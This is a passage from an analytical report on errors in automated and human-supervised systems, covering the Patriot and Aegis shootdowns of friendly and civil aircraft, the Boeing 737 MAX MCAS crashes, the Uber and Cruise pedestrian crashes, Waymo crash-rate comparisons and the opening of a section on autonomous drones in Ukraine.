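Restrictions can go too far. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to request permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot "out of the fight." Luckily, no more missiles came. He also warns that operators who trust the computer too little could be overwhelmed by a massed attack, the situation designers created automatic mode to handle.

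Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that CNA's Larry Lewis recommends "tactical patience," which means putting a machine at greater risk while it gathers better information. This would be easier with an uncrewed drone than with a Patriot battery that has soldiers inside. The Army instead varied the level of automation by type of target. Brookings cites a later manual that has crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule protects a friendly jet only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003, the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and, by CNA's account, the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

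## Two Aegis cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted its identification. Aegis, the US Navy's air defense system for cruisers and destroyers, leaves more of the identification to people, but its crews have also fired on the wrong aircraft. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board, although the ship's radar had tracked the airliner accurately. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members survived. The sailors on watch did not know that the equipment that should have marked the jet as friendly was faulty.

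### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Aegis detects aircraft by radar, gives each one a track number, calculates its course, speed and altitude, and shares the result with nearby ships over a data link. On the Vincennes it also sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries to aircraft once a minute. The crew could write rules that the computer applied automatically, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. One rule labeled a track "assumed enemy" if it was above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

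Sailors, not the Aegis system, identified the type of aircraft being tracked, using the radar track, IFF replies, airline schedules, radio calls and intelligence reports. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this. Only the captain or the tactical action officer could release a missile, and the captain did so by turning a key. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, the Vincennes's long-range missiles were semi-autonomous weapons. The ship also had two short-range guns for destroying missiles at the last moment. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

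Four large screens showed the crew each track's position, course and speed, and any label an operator had typed beside it. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To find it, an operator had to select the track and read a text panel on his own console. The panel listed the current altitude among about ten other items but did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Seven minutes in July 1988

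The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Shortly before July 3, 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both military and civil aircraft, and intelligence officers warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend.

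On the morning of July 3, the Vincennes and another American ship were fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Standing orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy." Investigators reconstructed the flight almost second by second from the Vincennes's data tapes.

| Universal Time | Distance from the Vincennes (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
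|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator has announced a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 15 | about 11,000 | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterward |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
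| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit the airliner |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's two large guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, which threw books and loose equipment across the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights. Rogers held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile point, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He did not want to let it come closer than 10 miles, because his defensive missiles became less effective at shorter range.

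The Vincennes radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. It sent more than half of them on a military frequency, and some of those addressed an "Iranian F-14." The warnings on the civil distress frequency gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to that frequency, since he was busy with the climb and talking to air traffic controllers. The lack of a reply was therefore weak evidence of hostility, as with IFF.

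### An IFF reply from another aircraft

About three minutes after takeoff, the sailor supervising identification saw two replies on his IFF indicator. One was in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The other was in Mode II, a military mode, and carried a code that intelligence officers had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

The second reply, a Mode II code, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. The airliner did not send it. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, and the ship's computer recorded only a Mode III code for this one. The indicator displayed only replies from inside its range gate, which the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew several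 miles toward the ship while the gate stayed near the airport. The weather that morning bent radio waves along the surface of the sea and carried them much further than usual.

A software error put the Patriot's range gate in the wrong place at Dhahran. On the Vincennes, the equipment kept the gate where the operator had left it, but he apparently did not realize that it had not followed the aircraft. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the gate follow the selected track automatically.

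The mistaken identification soon became harder to recognize as a guess. An operator typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen that also showed positions and speeds measured by radar. The captain's air defense adviser reported an F-14 to the task force commander, who had no data of his own to check the report. Another sailor queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the label stayed. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

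Sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, were tracking the same aircraft. One judged it no threat to his ship. Another identified it as a regular airline flight and said he told the officer in charge, who did not recall hearing it. Their task was easier because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading toward it, but their judgments show that the radar data did not clearly indicate a fighter.

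### The reused track number

The Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474. The Sides had numbered it 4131, and the Vincennes's system changed to that number within about a minute. At 06:51 a British warship used 4474 on the data link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. After that, anyone on the Vincennes who looked up the airliner's old number would have read the strike aircraft's course, speed and altitude.

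One operator did select 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the strike aircraft was at 11,900 feet and the airliner was at roughly 9,000 to 10,000 feet. Someone who read the strike aircraft's altitude and then the airliner's could have concluded that one aircraft had descended 2,000 feet or more. The strike aircraft was also flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385.

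The match in speed is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that no mix-up occurred on the link because two aircraft never shared the number 4131. That rules out a computer error, but not an error by someone still using the old number. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, used the inquiry's data to examine how much the change of numbers could have contributed to the confusion. The change can explain only part of it, because most of the reports of a descent came more than a minute after the operator had selected 4474.

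### Why the crew reported a descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the team, then began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the altitude on his own console was rising. He repeated the report whenever the voice circuit was free, because he feared that the gunboats were distracting the officers. Rogers's air defense adviser had the same altitude on his console but passed on the report without checking it. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who had made it.

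Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how experienced sailors could misread a working display. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. In their account, the petty officer perceived a dive because he was convinced that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and an attacking fighter would be likely to dive toward its target.

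This explanation fits the sequence of events but is difficult to test. The specialists reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed, and the inquiry said only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role." It also suggested a simpler explanation, that someone mistook range for altitude. The aircraft's range fell from 15 miles to 9 as it climbed, and the petty officer may have confused the two figures or read out the range to listeners who took it for altitude. Either way, the layout of the display would have contributed to the error. Both explanations could be right, since a man who expects an aircraft to dive is less likely to question a falling number.

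Several other sailors remembered a descent, but their accounts were not independent because they had been listening to the same voice circuit, and some of their memories may have come from after the missiles hit. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators matched to the airliner 33 seconds after impact, when it was falling into the sea. The ship's report that day also gave 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, that its speed was more than 500 miles per hour, and that it was outside its air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

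Senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not decisive, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on his ship and not answering. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe's argument depends heavily on the standing order, since an aircraft assumed to be an enemy had to be proved harmless. But the airliner's continued climb was one of the few signs that could have counted in its favor, and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

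The inquiry found no fault in Aegis that contributed to the shootdown, and Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that the blame fell on the operators. Blaming only the operators is too simple, because the IFF gate and the altitude display made errors more likely even though both worked as designed. The Pentagon partly accepted this point and announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The United States later paid $61.8 million in compensation without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents.

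### The Gettysburg fires on two F/A-18s

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships for more than a year. On December 21 the carrier's aircraft bombed Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*.

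Early on December 22, local time, an F/A-18 that had been refueling other jets was coming in to land on the carrier. Its crew saw the Gettysburg launch a missile and assumed the target was a drone. The missile then turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up from the sea.

The crew of a second F/A-18, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the distance at 100 feet. The ship also targeted a third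 F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

The Gettysburg's crew believed the jets were Houthi anti-ship missiles. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so a contact still approaching the carrier seemed likely to be hostile. A jet coming in to land flies toward the carrier, as an anti-ship missile does. The British Tornado had also resembled a missile as it descended toward its base in 2003.

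### Several checks fail together

The Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025, describes faults in most of the systems that could have corrected the crew's mistake. Link 16, a radio network through which aircraft and ships exchange positions and identities, had performed poorly for weeks. It had also been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's IFF equipment intermittently displayed old replies, failed to display replies in the encrypted military Mode 5, or failed to match a reply to the right track. The two jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown."

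The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar, and the watch was changing in the combat information center.

The IFF fault was especially dangerous because the sailors on watch did not know about it. Suppose that one missile and three friendly jets are approaching, and that working IFF misses 5 percent of friendly aircraft. By the formula used earlier for silent aircraft, the chance that an unidentified contact is hostile is

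1 / (1 + 0.05 × 3) ≈ 87%.

If a fault keeps every friendly reply off the screen, the chance is

1 / (1 + 1 × 3) = 25%.

The numbers are invented, and the Gettysburg's fault was intermittent, but the example shows how a crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working can become confident that a friendly jet is an enemy. The display looks the same whether the jet is an enemy or the IFF has failed. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This false belief resembles the automation bias of the Patriot crews.

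Others in the strike group had better information. At about the time of the first shot, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols where a display had earlier marked a missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet. It might have prevented the second shot, and the delay left the third jet in danger.

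### Seven days in forty-five

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the strike. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group-wide exercise to two days. An official on the group's staff told investigators that they had hurried through a list of tasks and never had the chance to fix what went wrong and try again.

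The cruiser's officers also took no part in planning the strike, even though their ship was responsible for air defense. Many of the crew did not understand when the jets would leave and return. After the Houthi attack began, commanders assigned some of the strike aircraft to intercept drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. His crew therefore did not reliably know where friendly aircraft should be when their equipment was least able to show where those aircraft were.

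Accounts of the investigation differ in how much they attribute to people and how much to equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, sailors who did not challenge mistakes and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but omits the IFF and Link 16 faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes in the same article.

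The investigators held the captain responsible, because he could have learned about the faults and compensated for them. They also wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy has withheld the names of those involved and any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had not properly assessed the combined risk of failing equipment and limited practice.

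A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem on the Gettysburg was "across the board" and affected more than cruisers. It was therefore a possible common-cause failure for the whole fleet, since two ships comparing their IFF displays could have seen the same error. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy found the fault's full extent only after one of them had shot down a jet. By December 2025 the Navy had started 15 training initiatives and spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, a figure that covers more than the IFF fault.

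### Correct data misread, defective data trusted

The Vincennes's crew could have corrected their mistake by looking at the screen again. The airliner's true altitude was on the petty officer's console, and its true IFF code was in the computer. Looking again might not have helped the Gettysburg's crew, because the friendly identification was missing from their console. They needed a source that did not depend on the ship's IFF or Link 16, such as a call to the carrier asking whether any jets were still in the air.

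A general instruction to trust the system, or to distrust it, is therefore a poor remedy, because more trust in the computer's data might have saved Flight 655, while more doubt might have saved the F/A-18. Operators need to know whether a particular reading is reliable at that moment. The Vincennes's sailors did not know their IFF indicator was still receiving replies from the airport, and the Gettysburg's did not know their IFF was failing, so both crews relied on their expectations.

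### What a fully automatic mode would have done

If each ship's computer had been free to fire by itself, the result would have depended on the rules people had given it. The Vincennes's rule for labeling high, fast aircraft as enemies would not have applied to Flight 655, which was below 14,000 feet and flying at less than 400 knots. An automatic mode that fired only on aircraft labeled by that rule would have spared the airliner. It would also have used the recorded altitude, so it would not have treated the airliner as diving.

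A computer following a broader rule could have done worse than the crew. If it had fired on every "unknown assumed enemy" that came within 20 miles, it would have destroyed the airliner about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did. It would also have endangered other flights from Iran that approached the ship. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and their routes covered at least half of its navigable waters. A computer that acted on labels the crew typed would have fired too, because an operator had already entered "F-14."

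In 2024 the computer would have had the same faulty IFF and Link 16 data as the crew. A rule limiting it to targets flying as fast as a cruise missile might have protected the jets, which were slowing down to land. But the Houthis were also sending drones, which fly much more slowly. A rule broad enough to cover both drones and missiles could have included a landing F/A-18, and identification would then have been the main safeguard. If the computer had fired on every unidentified contact approaching the carrier, it would probably have attacked both jets. It might also have fired on a third jet, which the crew targeted but did not shoot at.

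## The Boeing 737 MAX and driverless car accidents

The Patriot battalion that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 apparently had no working data recorder, so nobody can be certain what its computer detected. Airliners and driverless cars record far more, and investigators have used those recordings to reconstruct four accidents. In all four, the software did what its designers had specified. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after their software pushed the nose down. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

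### One sensor and two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply up. To make it handle like the older models, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to AirlineRatings. If the reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

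The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Technicians had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair, and nobody had caught the error. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less firmly. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

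Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety assessment rated the hazard in normal flight as "major," two levels below "catastrophic." At that level, Boeing did not have to show that the aircraft could tolerate the failure of a single sensor. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and respond as they would to any runaway stabilizer. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but did not reproduce the other effects of a false sensor reading. During development, Boeing had also raised the maximum amount MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation.

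Besides activating MCAS, a false sensor reading made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that multiple alerts overwhelmed the crew and that Boeing had given pilots inadequate documentation. The manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing had counted on the pilots as a safeguard against sensor failure, but the same failure made their job much harder, so the safeguard was not independent of the failure.

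The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer's hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

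Albright (2019), a pilot, worries that blaming the aircraft's design will hide the need for better pilot training. Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash did list crew performance and maintenance among nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they included anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so the list is not a ranking of causes. The design deserves the most weight because it was the same in both crashes, while the airline, the crew and the cause of the false reading differed.

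Boeing said its software changes would prevent those flight conditions from "ever happening again," the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but this is not necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

### The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg

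On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had converted, and a safety driver was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

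| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
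| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software could not predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's class and tracking history, the record of where the object had been. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her tracking history, so it never had a long enough record to show that she was walking steadily across the road. The lost history did more harm than the misidentification,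 because her path was the same whether the software classified her as a bicycle or a pedestrian.

Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, although its test drivers sometimes encountered them and its training covered them. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have saved her. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 meters from the point of impact. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could increase, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 meters.

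By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. The software then suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce its severity. Immediate braking at the permitted maximum of 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the speed would have fallen only to the low or mid-30s. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

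The delay was also meant to give the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. While the car was moving that night, she looked down toward where she had put her phone 34 percent of the time. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds.

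The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the collision and traced several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. That is plausible, but treating her distraction as the main cause understates Uber's part. The NTSB itself calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of trusting automation too much, and Uber did too little to supervise the driver with the camera it had pointed at her.

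Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. This factory system was the only safeguard that depended on neither Uber's software nor the driver's attention. However, its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit.

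### The robotaxi that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from reports Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her trapped legs made a wheel slip, which triggered a mode that stopped the car. Without that, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

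A safety feature caused the car's second movement. After a collision, a driverless car is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this impact as a side collision and made the car pull over.

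The software therefore had to choose a safe response using the same perception that had just failed. It had last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software did not recognize them.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. He has the better case, since according to the technical report that Cruise itself commissioned, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. He also faults the car for missing earlier signs of danger. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had braked when she entered its lane.

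Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis, which had blocked streets in San Francisco, may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. Staying put can also be dangerous. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating Cruise since December 2022 because its cars braked too hard or became immobilized, and it notes that both can increase the risk of a crash. Since neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe, the car's software has to select one using information that may be wrong.

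Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers are involved in a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles, according to the benchmark used by Waymo, a rival robotaxi company. If every recurrence caused a serious injury, this one fault would have produced such crashes at 5 to 50 percent of the human rate.

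### What Cruise withheld

By the time Cruise briefed regulators on October 3, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Koopman. Its staff did not mention the dragging to NHTSA. They tried to show a video of the whole accident, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it filed that afternoon and a follow-up report the next week. It gave NHTSA the full video on October 3, which makes it less likely that the company planned to hide the dragging permanently. But NHTSA says it had requested the video and discovered the omission only by watching it.

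According to Cruise, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it hired, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings. Smith (2024) notes that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The charge concerned the written report, so it is compatible with Quinn Emanuel's finding about the spoken briefings.

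Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA. California's utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). These payments come to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more. California suspended them on October 24, 2023, and Cruise later cut 24 percent of its workforce. Koopman thinks the company's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the accident itself, forced it to shut down its service.

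### Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Single accidents cannot show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall. The best evidence concerns Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers on similar streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The first three rows of the table use Waymo's figures, and the last row gives the IIHS rates as Smart Cities Dive reports them.

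| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Driverless crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any crash reportable to police | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both rely on crash reports that Waymo filed. IIHS found a 76 percent reduction in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin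 result means very little.

The figure for serious injuries also rests on few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is still large. Deaths are harder to compare because fatal crashes are so rare. American drivers have roughly one per 90 million miles, so at that rate even 271 million miles would produce only about three. Proving a low rate would take far more driving.

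Differences in reporting probably make Waymo look worse, if anything. Companies must report even minor contact, while NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts the human rate for this underreporting when it compares crashes with any injury, but not when it compares crashes with serious injuries.

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes reported by all driverless operators and found that about half of the driverless cars were unoccupied. In the sample Jang compared with human crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of all driverless crashes and 44 percent of those with a passenger in the driverless car. Someone was hurt in 66 percent of the human crashes, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. If Waymo's injury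 crashes rose in the same proportion with a passenger always on board, its 82 percent reduction would shrink to about 72 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the sample was small and trips with passengers may take place on different roads or at different times of day.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Both comparisons also leave out freeways. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on those roads, but other companies have not published enough mileage for a similar comparison. Cruise also had permission to carry passengers without a safety driver.

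### Advantages over armed forces

Civil investigators can publish what they find. Anyone can read how Uber's software classified Herzberg moment by moment, whereas South Africa's government kept its report on the Lohatla gun accident secret. Civil reporting is still imperfect. Jang found that in at least 18 percent of crashes with an airbag deployment, the operator's written account omitted the airbag, although a separate field on the form recorded it. But NHTSA could compare Cruise's account with a video and punish the company for the difference. Armed forces could adopt much of this without publishing anything by requiring units and manufacturers to report every failure to an investigator outside their chain of command.

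Militaries cannot easily reproduce the conditions that make civil crash rates measurable. Waymo's cars drive the same streets every day, so each mile adds to the evidence. The Patriots of 2003 engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month, and the next war was likely to involve different missiles and airspace. Repetition also helps only if engineers act on what they see, and Uber had not done so for people who crossed away from crosswalks.

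An enemy would also study a weapon's software for weaknesses, unlike a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car. The false reading on the Lion Air flight came from a repair error, and Boeing could remove the danger by comparing two sensors. An enemy who learned that a weapon relied on one sensor would try to deceive it. If the manufacturer added a second, the enemy would look for a way to deceive both. If a drone's software discarded tracking history when it reclassified an object, as Uber's did, an enemy might disguise a vehicle so that its classification kept changing.

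Cars and airliners usually have a safe state to fall back on. The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, and a car can normally stop. An air defense battery that holds fire avoids hitting a friendly jet but may let a real missile through. A loitering munition in flight could dive into open ground instead of attacking, but only if it can tell that the ground is empty. It would have to choose its crash site with the same camera that may have just misidentified its target. Cruise's robotaxi had a similar failure when it pulled over without detecting the woman beneath it.

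## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

Two attacks in Ukraine are among the best-documented cases in which drones may have killed people after choosing their own targets. In 2024, Ukraine reportedly sent ten small drones to the front near Bakhmut to attack whatever they detected. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone bound for a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a building and killed three civilians. The evidence comes from interviews, wreckage and footage of the aftermath, because nobody has published second-by-second data like that which investigators had from the Uber and Cruise cars.

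### The trial near Bakhmut

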